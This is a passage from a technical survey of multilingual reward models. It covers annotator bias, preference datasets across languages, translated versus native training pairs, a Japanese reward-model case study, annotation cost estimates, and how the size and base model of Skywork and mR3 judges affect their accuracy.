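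Elle also tested for social stereotypes, and the result depended on the test. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, a set of questions in which a stereotype suggests the wrong answer. But it consistently favoured the stereotype on StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation, so testing on BBQ alone would have missed this bias.

### How annotators shape the labels

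Preference labels reflect the views of the people who supply them. All the annotators for NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset worked in the United States, for example, and many datasets come without this information. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets and noted that people who don't speak it often hear it as offensive. Annotators who react this way could reject a good answer because of its dialect.

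Combining annotators' votes can hide disagreement. Suppose a prompt asks how to tell a manager about a mistake. Annotators from one country, who make up 80% of the total, all prefer a blunt answer. The other 20% come from elsewhere and all prefer an indirect one. If each label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the blunt answer wins 80% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model learns a score difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If each label is the majority vote of three annotators, the blunt answer wins more often:

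0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The difference rises to 2.15, as if only about 10% of people preferred the indirect answer. If everyone votes on every pair, the blunt answer always wins and the labels don't record the minority's preference. Keeping the individual votes preserves the split, but best-of-n selection would still choose the blunt answer every time.

Instructions that tell annotators what to value can reduce disagreement, but the labels then reflect the views of whoever wrote the instructions. The visible weights in *From Constitutions to Control* make those views explicit. Developers can also fix the direction of a criterion and let the preference data determine how much it matters. Rudeness, for example, could then only lower the score. The paper's model left the direction open for two criteria about political arguments. The paper's approach also makes it harder for the reward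 model to learn prejudices that none of the criteria describe.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a consistent tilt in a learned reward reflects the people who gave the feedback. More labels from the same people would therefore not remove it. The argument assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it exactly. Christian and colleagues' experiments had neither, and reward models trained on identical labels still differed because of their base models. A developer with perfectly representative annotators could therefore still get a reward model that did not represent them.

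### One shared reward model or several

The main argument for several reward models is that a single score cannot satisfy groups that want different things. With separate models, the indirect answer in the example above could still score well for the people who prefer it.

Telling a shared model which group to represent does not seem to be enough, at least for older reward models with a scoring layer. Elle tried three kinds of instruction, such as asking the model to answer as a member of a given group. The effects were small, and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. Current generative judges may follow such instructions more reliably, but Elle did not test any.

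A shared model has the advantage of more data. If it takes about 100,000 pairs to override a base model's values, a separate model trained on a few thousand pairs from Maltese speakers might mostly reflect the values of Llama or Qwen. Several such models built on the same base could also share its leanings and offer less variety than their number suggests. A shared model can still learn different preferences for different languages, because it can detect the language of the prompt. The prompt's language doesn't help it distinguish between people who disagree but write in the same language.

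Separate models also require someone to decide who belongs to which group. Speakers of African American Language disagree about how a chatbot should talk to them, so a single model for all of them would still favour some speakers' preferences over others'. A system that guessed a user's group from their dialect could be intrusive or wrong.

Developers can train reward models on patterns of disagreement instead of sorting people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* did this with sets of eight reward models, without needing information about anyone's nationality or politics. This seems the more promising approach for contested questions, though those eight models also shared a base model.

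Many judgements need only one reward model. Whether a proof is valid or a Maltese sentence is grammatical does not depend on the user's politics, and splitting the data between models would only make each one less accurate. For advice and opinion, a project like EuroLLM could use several reward models and keep the answer each one scores highest. Its language model would then learn from more than one view of a good answer, but people from the groups concerned would still need to check that the answers differed because of preferences rather than errors.

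## How to obtain preference data in many languages

Several of the weaknesses described so far arise because nearly all public preference pairs are in English, so reward models are trained on few examples of what speakers of Estonian or Maltese consider a good answer. A developer can train on English pairs and rely on the base model to generalize to other languages, translate the English pairs, or produce new pairs in each language. Researchers have tried all three approaches, and the results seem to conflict.

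### Public sources

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* is the dataset with the fewest complications. Of its 40,476 samples, 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each sample. NVIDIA kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the sample if even those were far apart. It also told annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language, a fault that many judges overlook. The answers come from models whose terms allow commercial use. The main drawback is the small size of the multilingual subset. Chinese makes up 30% of it, while Dutch, Polish, Vietnamese and Indonesian have fewer than 200 samples each.

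Chatbot Arena offers far more votes, with less control over who casts them. LMArena (2025), which runs the site, released about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. They cover over 100 languages, and slightly more than half are in English. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), which describes multilingual judges trained partly on this set, reports that 10% of it is in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The Polish share is around 14,000 votes, about 80 times the number of Polish samples in HelpSteer3. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* gives the licence as CC BY 4.0. Visitors could also vote that both answers were bad, which could help a developer set a common zero point for the scores.

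The French government runs a similar site. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report over 250,000 votes by February 2026, with about 89% of the site's data in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used a newer release and extracted 137,293 French conversations with a clear winner. The licence is open, but Termignon and colleagues warn that answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones may not be used for training, only for analysis and evaluation. The site had 104 models in February, 29 of them proprietary. If every pair of models were equally likely, about 48% of pairs would include at least one proprietary model.

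*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Meta paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to make. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice.

Other datasets rely on language models for some or all of their labels. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write preference pairs in five languages. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 pairs, which record differences in values between countries but are all in English. The Nemotron-Cascade pairs, which NVIDIA selected from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, WildGuard and other sets, also serve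 as English training data.

| Dataset | Size | Languages | Origin of the labels | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 samples | English and 13 others | Three to five paid annotators per sample | CC BY 4.0 |
| Arena 140K | About 140,000 votes | Over 100, about half English | Visitors to the site | CC BY 4.0, but many answers come from commercial models |
| compar:IA | Over 250,000 votes | About 89% French | Visitors to the site | Etalab 2.0, with limits on training |
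| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Paid annotators | Public download; some answers come from Llama |
| Nemotron-Cascade | About 81,000 pairs | English | Mixed; people labelled the HelpSteer parts | CC BY 4.0 |
| M-Preference Collection (M-Prometheus) | 10,000 pairs per language | French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese, Hindi, plus an older English set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Public download |
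| PLURAL | About 500,000 pairs | English | Language models, from survey answers | Public download |

More multilingual preference datasets exist than a developer can use. *CAPO* (2025) lists four earlier projects that built such data and never released it. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) combined the training splits of HelpSteer3 and CARE, two datasets labelled by native speakers, and had only 4,885 samples in 14 languages.

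### Languages with almost no data

HelpSteer3 covers only seven of the EU's official languages besides English. The 16 it lacks include Czech, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Romanian and Swedish. M-Prometheus adds synthetic pairs in Greek, and compar:IA had collected 1,240 Danish prompts by February 2026, before its launch in Denmark. For most of the rest, the Arena votes are the main public source of preference data.

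Anugraha and colleagues show how little multilingual preference data Arena provides. They kept 20,440 Arena examples in 72 languages and grouped them by each language's digital resources, using a common classification that runs from class 0 (almost none) to class 5 (the most).

| Resource class | Number of languages | Arena examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 15,426 |
| 4 | 18 | 4,722 |
| 3 | 22 | 227 |
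| 0 to 2 | 21 | 33 |

The table leaves out Klingon, which the classification does not cover, and the other rows are as the researchers report them. Class 3, which includes Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian, averages about ten examples per language. Maltese and Irish are in class 2, which has four examples in all. The researchers removed easy examples and kept about a sixth of the Arena data, so the full set probably has more, but still only dozens of votes for a typical class 3 language. The training data for a model trained on "72 languages" may therefore include only one preference in some of them.

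### English pairs on a multilingual base model

The main evidence for using English alone is a 2024 experiment by Hong and colleagues. Reward models trained on 86,000 English pairs beat those trained on machine translations of the same pairs by three to four points on average. The table shows the English-trained model's lead in each test language. The columns that exclude reasoning average the other three RewardBench categories.

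| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, all categories | Llama 3.2 3B, without reasoning | Qwen2.5 3B, all categories | Qwen2.5 3B, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

In Chinese, the English-trained models' advantage comes entirely from reasoning, which is mostly code and mathematics. On ordinary Chinese chat, they were 14 and 11 points less accurate than the Chinese-trained models, and the Llama-based one was only 54.7% accurate, not much better than guessing. English preference data seems to transfer well to Spanish and Italian, but less reliably to everyday conversation in a more distant language.

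To explain the overall advantage, the researchers measured how much each kind of training blurred the differences between languages. They fed a model the same passage in five languages and stacked the final hidden states as the rows of a matrix. They then calculated

share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest, which describe how strongly the rows extend in different directions. If the five hidden states were identical, the share would be 1. If they were equally long and at right angles to each other, it would be 0.2. English training kept the share closest to that of the base model, while Korean training raised it most. This fits the accuracy results, but it is a correlation, and the damage might come from poor translations rather than from the Korean language.

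Hong and colleagues also used the reward models to choose training pairs for a larger Qwen model. The reward models trained on English led to results at most 1.5 points worse than those trained on the target language, and sometimes better.

Newer results are less favourable to training on English alone. Anugraha and colleagues compared their mR3 judges with R3, an earlier family trained only on English. At 8 billion parameters, the underlying Qwen3 model scored 86.6% on M-REWARDBENCH and 82.0% on MM-Eval before any judge training. R3 scored 85.9% and 80.0%, slightly worse than the model it started from. mR3 scored 88.4% and 84.8%. But mR3 was trained on 100,000 examples and R3 on 14,000, so the added languages may not explain the whole difference.

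### Translated pairs

Machine translation can turn every English preference pair into a pair in any language the translator handles. *Relic* (2025) used it even for test data, translating three English datasets and checking the results by hand, because good preference sets were hard to obtain for low-resource Indian languages.

A correctly translated answer can still be wrong for local readers. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a small herb to plant in the backyard. An English dataset might favour thyme or rosemary, while an Indian user would expect tulsi or curry leaves. The project's annotators therefore edited machine-translated prompts and answers, replacing foreign references where necessary, to produce 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. This editing takes much more work than plain translation, but annotators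 don't have to write everything from scratch.

Translation can also create preference pairs as a by-product. When a person corrects a machine translation, the corrected version is better than the original almost by definition. *CAPO* used such corrections as chosen responses and the uncorrected translations as rejected ones, with 100 training pairs for each of eight translation directions. Translation agencies and public institutions may hold many more such pairs. These pairs teach a model to judge fluency and accuracy but not, for example, whether advice is helpful.

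### Feedback produced in the target language

M-Prometheus is the main evidence for producing data directly in each language. Pombal and colleagues started from 1,000 English grading rubrics. For each rubric, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote instructions in the target language, then five answers to each instruction, meant to deserve grades from 1 to 5. They paired the best answer with each of the others, and the second-best with the second-worst, which gave five preference pairs per instruction. No person labelled the pairs. The preferred answer in each pair is the one written to deserve the higher grade, and the flaws in a deliberately bad answer may be easier to spot than the mistakes language models make when asked for a good answer.

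To compare this data with translations, the team trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, all with the same English data in their training mix. Each judge then picked the best of 30 answers from a small Qwen model in French, Chinese and Hindi, a method called best-of-n selection. The last column shows the expected win rate of the selected answers against the small model's ordinary answers.

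| Data added to the English set | MM-Eval | M-REWARDBENCH | Win rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 78.2 | 61.4 |
| Translations into three languages | 62.8 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| New data in three languages | 64.8 | 76.9 | 68.7 |
| New data in five languages | 66.2 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| Graded translations | 67.5 | 78.0 | 59.7 |

The new data scored two points higher than the translations on MM-Eval and on selection, but more than a point lower on M-REWARDBENCH. Pombal and colleagues' claim that native data is crucial seems too strong, because native data in three languages barely changed the MM-Eval score compared with English alone, and translations also improved selection a lot. Adding Greek and Hindi made selection worse, even though Hindi was one of the test languages, so some of these differences are probably noise. The two datasets also differed in author as well as method,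 since Claude wrote the new data and GPT-4 wrote the set that was translated.

Of all the additions, the graded translations in the last row raised the MM-Eval score the most. Claude wrote source texts for eight translation directions and translated each text at five levels of quality. Most of the gain came on MM-Eval's pairs that test for unwanted language switching, where many newer judges still do badly. A developer could add such data cheaply.

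Annotators can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a language model writes four answers to the same prompt independently, all four tend to reflect similar values. On average, 15% of such sets included an answer that reflected traditional values, so annotators who preferred one usually could not choose it. Asking the model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In tests with simulated annotators, training on the more varied answers steered language models towards a chosen set of values in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while training on independently written answers gave results close to chance. Paying Maltese speakers to choose between four answers that all reflect similar American values would therefore reveal little about their preferences.

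The language of a prompt does not reliably indicate which region it is about. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, 13.1% of the questions about regional knowledge were in a language foreign to the region. A set of prompts written in Maltese would miss questions about Malta that people ask in English.

### Building a Japanese reward model from English pairs

In a July 2026 study at Preferred Networks, Yang tried to build a strong Japanese reward model almost entirely from English data. Good Japanese preference data was scarce, and the company wanted training data it could use commercially, which ruled out several of the best open datasets. Yang therefore used the Nemotron-Cascade preference pairs. Before using them, Yang needed a way to test the model in Japanese and decided to translate RewardBench 2.

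The first attempt translated the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response in separate calls to a language model. The translations read well, but a model that sees only the rejected response tends to improve it, which makes it harder to tell from the chosen one. Terms were also translated inconsistently. In a question about a princess, the word "bastard" became "selfish" in one field and "buster" in another.

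Translating the whole item in one call fixed these problems. Yang scored both versions with five reward models that had trained on neither translation. All five did better on the whole-item version, by about three points on average, which is good evidence that separate translation had removed useful differences. However, a translator that sees both answers might also exaggerate their differences, which would raise scores too. Having Japanese readers compare a sample with the English originals would show whether this happened, but Yang does not report doing this.

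Yang then made three Japanese versions of the test, with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3-235B and the company's own translation model, plamo-translate. A fourth version, by gpt-oss, was unusable because the translations contained some of the model's reasoning. Yang also trained reward models on English pairs combined with Japanese translations, using a single translator for each model. Every reward model scored highest on the test translated by the same model as its training data. The one trained on Gemma's translations scored 85.5 on Gemma's test and 72.1 on plamo-translate's.

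This translator bias is large enough to reverse most rankings. Differences in test difficulty cannot explain why each model did best on a different test. Yang attributes the bias to each translator's recognisable style, which the reward model learns to favour.

Yang averaged the scores on the three tests and treats the result as neutral. Averaging is much better than relying on one test, but some bias remains. If a model gains 9 points on the test by the translator that produced its training data, its average is still 3 points too high. This does no harm in comparisons between Yang's three mixed models, because each has one favourable test, but it favours them over models that have none, such as those trained only on English or made by other companies. A stricter comparison would leave out the test by the translator that produced the training data.

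With the averaged score, Yang compared three ways of using the same pairs:

- Training only on English gave 81.0 on the English test and a reasonable score in Japanese.
- Training only on the Japanese translations lowered the English score to 73.4 and did not beat the English-trained model in Japanese.
- Training on both versions of every pair gave the best Japanese score and kept almost all the accuracy in English.

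The evidence that the Japanese-only model failed is convincing, because it did not win even though one of the three tests favoured it. The mixture's advantage in Japanese is less certain, because the same test favoured the mixture over the English-only model.

As Yang combined more sources of preference pairs, up to seven, accuracy eventually fell. The balance between subjects such as mathematics and safety mattered more than the number of sources.

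The final model has 31 billion parameters and was trained on about 81,000 pairs, though it is unclear whether this counts each pair once or once per language. In Japanese, it scored 82.9, while the best open model tested, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 77.9. NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model scored 82.6 in Japanese, a difference Yang describes as within the noise. In English, the final model trailed NVIDIA's by 1.7 points.

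Preferred Networks ran all these tests itself. The final model trained on plamo-translate's output, and one of the three tests came from the same translator, so the model's score is probably somewhat too high. It may be slightly behind NVIDIA's model in Japanese, and its true lead over Skywork's is probably less than five points. Still, matching or nearly matching a model more than twice the size with so few pairs is a good result. All the test items were originally in English, so they don't test whether the model recognises the right level of politeness in a Japanese business letter.

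### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish replacing English data from adding to it. Hong and colleagues replaced English pairs with translations and got worse results on average. Yang's Japanese-only model also failed to improve on English. In M-Prometheus and Yang's mixed models, adding other languages to the English data usually helped. Keeping the English pairs is therefore consistent with both sets of findings.

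The studies also used different kinds of target-language data. Hong and colleagues used machine translations, while M-Prometheus used text that Claude had written in each language. Neither tested pairs labelled by native speakers. Anugraha and colleagues' results roughly indicate what human labels add. They tested two of NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter judges, one trained on English data and the other on a larger set in 13 languages. The multilingual judge scored 0.8 points higher on both M-REWARDBENCH and MM-Eval, but 1.2 points lower on *IndoPref* (2025), a set of Indonesian answers judged by native speakers. These differences are small, perhaps because HelpSteer3 has so few samples in most languages.

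Translated tests tend to favour translated training data. In the M-Prometheus experiments, translations beat new data only on M-REWARDBENCH, which is itself a translation. Pombal and colleagues suspect that the same bias explains an earlier result in favour of translation, from a judge called Hercule, whose developers had tested it only on translated material. Yang's results make this explanation more plausible. They also strengthen Hong and colleagues' conclusion, since any bias towards translated text should have helped the models that lost.

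Finally, the answer may depend on how well the base model knows the language, but there is little evidence on this. Hong and colleagues tested no language with fewer resources than Korean. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning rather than reward models, training in English raised scores by 1.8 points in Telugu and 1.5 in Swahili but only 0.6 in Spanish, so transfer is not always weaker in languages with less text. None of the comparisons between English, translated and native preference pairs includes Maltese or Irish, where developers would most need the answer.

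For now, the most defensible approach is to keep the English pairs, add translations of whole items, and spend any budget for human annotators on what translation cannot supply. Using several translators for the training data might also stop the model from learning one translator's style, though none of these studies tested this. The prompt's language also matters when the two responses in a pair are in different languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found that the language model they trained did worse in six of seven languages, by up to 4.7 points in French, when the prompt was in the language of the rejected response instead of the chosen one.

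### The cost of 5,000 human-labelled pairs in each of 24 languages

Suppose a public project wanted 5,000 pairs in each official language of the EU. That is about twice what HelpSteer3 has in Chinese, its largest language after English. The cost depends mainly on how many people judge each pair, how long they take and what they earn:

cost = (pairs needed / share kept) × judgements per pair × hours per judgement × hourly pay × overhead

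The central estimate below assumes that:

- three people judge each pair, the minimum in HelpSteer3;
- the project keeps 80% of the pairs and drops the rest as ties, invalid answers or serious disagreements;
- each judgement takes six minutes, since a typical multilingual HelpSteer3 sample has about 4,400 characters to read and annotators must also explain their choice;
- annotators earn $40 an hour, towards the lower end of the $28 to $90 that Meta paid for Community Alignment;
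- recruitment, training and quality checks add 30%.

To keep the 120,000 pairs it needs, the project would have to collect 150,000. That takes 450,000 judgements, or 45,000 hours. At $40 an hour, pay comes to $1.8 million, and overhead raises the total to about $2.3 million, or just under $20 for each pair kept. Generating the answers with a language model would add a few thousand dollars at most.

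| Change to the central estimate | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $2.3 million |
| One judgement per pair | $0.8 million |
| Pay of $28 an hour | $1.6 million |
| Pay of $90 an hour | $5.3 million |
| Ten minutes per judgement | $3.9 million |

The central estimate of $5.20 per judgement seems realistic, because it is close to an older figure for Llama 2. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on human preference data for that model. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons, which works out at a little under $6 each.

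Crowdsourcing could be cheaper. Agarwal and colleagues paid people in India, Brazil and Japan $8 an hour to judge which answers fitted their country's values. But that is below the minimum wage in countries such as Germany and France. The platform they used also had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the study there, and it may well have too few Maltese speakers. Each language needs nearly 1,900 hours of annotation, slightly more than a year of full-time work, so a university or public broadcaster in Malta could probably organise it with a few dozen part-time annotators.

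The project could also skip English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Polish, which each already have thousands of human judgements. This would reduce the cost to about $1.9 million. But the savings are smaller than they look, because the Portuguese comparisons come from Brazil and the Polish votes come from anonymous visitors to a website.

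## How large the model should be, what to build it on and what it should output

Human labels for 120,000 pairs in 24 languages would cost a public project millions of dollars. Training a reward model with 8 billion parameters on those pairs would take about four hours per pass on one accelerator. The model's size matters more once it is in use, because developers run a reward model over far more text than they train it on.

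### What size costs

Reward models usually use two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB of memory for its weights, and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, which requires at least two 80 GB accelerators. A moderate-sized model, with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, fits on one.

Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a developer wants to score 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers average 500 tokens. That makes 640 million tokens, so for a model with N parameters:

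time in seconds = 2 × N × 640,000,000 / (4 × 10¹⁴)

The last number is how many useful operations the accelerator performs each second, here about 40% of the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | GPU-hours to score all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 3.4 GB | 1.5 |
| 8B | 16 GB | 7 |
| 14B | 28 GB | 12 |
| 27B | 54 GB | 24 |
| 32B | 64 GB | 28 |
| 70B | 140 GB | 62 |

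These figures leave out the prompts, and they depend on how the model splits text into tokens. If a model needs twice as many tokens for Maltese as for English, scoring the Maltese answers takes twice as long. The formula also applies only to models that use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it can need a lot of memory but little computing time.

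Repeating the job in 24 languages would take about 170 GPU-hours at 8B and 1,500 at 70B, or roughly $500 and $4,500 at $3 an hour. Both are small compared with the cost of the labels, and generating the answers would probably cost more than scoring them. A project that selects its training data once could therefore afford a 70B reward model if the larger model chose better data. Size is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, where the reward model occupies accelerators for the whole run and training has to wait for its scores.

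### What size buys in English

Skywork's second-generation reward models provide the best public evidence on how large a reward model should be, because Skywork trained several sizes on the same data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how the company prepared that data in two stages.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million preference pairs, some labelled by people and others by language models. Skywork trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the people's labels, and then searched its pool for pairs similar to the test pairs. It retrieved eight for each test pair that the model ranked wrongly. If the model gave the correct ranking a probability p and so ranked the pair correctly, Skywork retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is one pair at 90% and four at 60%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar pairs labelled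 by people as examples.

The second stage processed the rest of the pool without human labelling. Skywork kept a pair if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. Skywork also trained a separate reward model on only human-verified pairs and used it to check the labels further.

Curation mattered more than the number of pairs. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on Skywork's starting model. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. In another test, of the first round only, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to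 the gain from filtering by language models alone.

The table shows the finished models and two older ones. Factuality is a category of RewardBench 2, and the last column gives accuracy on RM-Bench when style favours the wrong answer.

| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Factuality | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 65.8 | 59.7 |
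| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 76.2 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B, second version | 71.2 | 76.7 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 74.1 | 54.0 |

The 1.7B model beat INF-ORM, the earlier leader, on average and on five of the seven benchmarks, with about a fortieth of the parameters. The two models had different training data, so this result shows how much better data can help. Size still matters, because among the models that Skywork trained on the same data, the larger one always had the higher average. The 1.7B model also scored 8 points lower than INF-ORM on factuality, probably because a small model stores fewer facts. Its average is therefore a poor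 reason to choose it for filtering answers by accuracy.

The Qwen3 models gained less from each step up in size, first 4.3 points, then 2.6, then 1.5. The 8B Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the 8B Qwen3 model, so the choice of base model mattered more than going from 1.7B to 8B. The reason for Llama's lead is unclear. Skywork trained nothing larger than 8B, citing the cost of training and deployment, so it is also unclear how much a 27B model would gain from the same data.

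### How mR3 works

Those seven benchmarks are all essentially in English. For other languages, the best evidence on size comes from mR3, a family of generative judges that Anugraha and colleagues trained at 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on 100,000 examples in 72 languages.

An mR3 judge receives an instruction, the user's prompt, one or more answers, and a rubric that describes what each grade or verdict means. It writes its reasoning, then a short explanation, then the verdict. The verdict can be a grade for one answer, a choice between two, or a true-or-false judgement. Users can change the rubric without retraining the judge.

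The researchers started with more than three million examples from public datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics for those that had none, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acted as the teacher by writing reasoning and verdicts. It did this in three ways for each example:

- with the instructions and reasoning in English;
- with the instructions in the example's language and the reasoning in English;
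- with both in the example's language.

The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They then dropped the examples that a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered correctly in all five attempts. From the 441,199 that remained, they chose 100,000, favouring hard ones. Just over half of the final set concerns safety. About 36% comes from Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, so although mR3 covers many languages, ordinary human preferences make up a minority of its training data.

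### Whether small models hold up in other languages

The table compares the three sizes with the untrained 14B model and the teacher. INCLUDE tests general and regional knowledge, and RTP-LX tests whether a judge recognises toxic text.

| Test | Languages | mR3 4B | mR3 8B | mR3 14B | Qwen3 14B, untrained | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1 (English) | 89.7 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
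| M-REWARDBENCH | 23 | 87.6 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| MM-Eval | 18 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 85.0 |
| IndoPref | 1 (Indonesian) | 72.2 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| INCLUDE | 44 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 70.6 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| RTP-LX | 27 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 91.3 |

Increasing mR3's size from 4B to 14B added 1.1 points in English, 1.6 on M-REWARDBENCH, 3.4 on MM-Eval and 7.6 on INCLUDE. Size therefore seems to help more outside English, especially when judging requires regional knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that Skywork's 1.7B model would match a much larger one in Estonian, though mR3 is a different kind of model and neither study tested that directly.

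Anugraha and colleagues emphasise that their 14B judge, mR3, beats its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, which is about nine times its size. Over the first four tests in the table, mR3 averages 85.0 and the teacher averages 84.1. However, the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so mR3 saves memory but not computing time. The teacher is also slightly better on INCLUDE and RTP-LX.

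Much of mR3's performance comes from its base model. Qwen3 14B already averages 83.9 on the same four tests without mR3's training, which added 1.1 points. At 4B, the training added 2.7 points. The older Qwen2.5 14B averaged 80.8 after the same training, below mR3 4B's 83.1, so using a newer base model helped more than having 3.5 times as many parameters.

### What helped mR3 and what did not

The researchers ran their smaller experiments on the 4B model and averaged the scores from seven tests. The untrained model scored 79.6, and training on 10,000 examples raised this to 80.5. Training on 25,000 or 50,000 did no better, but 100,000 reached 82.1. It would be risky to conclude from a pilot with 10,000 examples that more data won't help.

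A good teacher was essential. With reasoning from a weaker teacher, the average fell to 78.2, below the untrained model's score. Ordering the examples from easy to hard helped only slightly, giving 82.1 against 81.7 for a random order.

Replacing the second half of the training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts gave a disappointing average of 80.4, although it improved the score on toxic text. Three passes of reinforcement learning also took about 770 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for three passes of ordinary training on all 100,000 examples.

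In an experiment on R3, the team's earlier English-only model family, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 83.5% to 71.2% without the written reasoning and to 76.3% without the rubric. Dropping the short explanation made almost no difference, so its value is to the reader.

The mR3 judges were most accurate when the instructions and reasoning were in English. They were less accurate when reasoning in the user's language, but training improved their accuracy most in that setting. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the 14B models' reasoning on a scale of 1 to 3. In the user's language, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3 without this training. Some readers preferred mR3's reasoning in their own language to its English reasoning. In one Chinese example, only the Chinese reasoning mentioned a possible bias against Chinese minorities.

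Results varied in the three languages that were not in mR3's training data. Ratings rose a lot in Albanian, from 1.8 to 2.9 for factual correctness. In Javanese they rose from 1.3 to 2.0, still well below the 2.7 for English reasoning, and in Telugu they did not improve. Each of these languages had only one annotator, who rated 15 questions per model, so the evidence for each is weak. The only official EU languages in the study were Spanish and Portuguese.

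Anugraha and colleagues also used two judges to choose DPO training pairs for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4.1 mini then compared the trained models' answers with its own on difficult requests in 23 languages. The win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% with mR3 14B as the judge and to 47.0% with NVIDIA's 49B multilingual judge, even though NVIDIA's judge had scored almost 10 points lower on MM-Eval. Training with mR3 gave better results on general knowledge and mathematics.

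### A score or a written judgement

A reward model with a scoring layer can be as accurate as a generative judge of the same size. Skywork's 8B model and mR3 8B, both built on the same Qwen3 model, score within 0.2 points of each other on M-REWARDBENCH, although Skywork trained almost entirely on English pairs. Their scores might differ more on native material or in low-resource languages, since M-REWARDBENCH includes neither.

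Written reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the answer for itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared its Llama-based 8B model with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on JudgeBench. With o3-mini at high effort, the results were:

| JudgeBench category | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 76.6 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 75.5 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 89.3 | 87.5 |
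| Coding | 78.6 | 100 |

Current reasoning models are much stronger than o3-mini, so the best judges would probably now lead in more of these categories.

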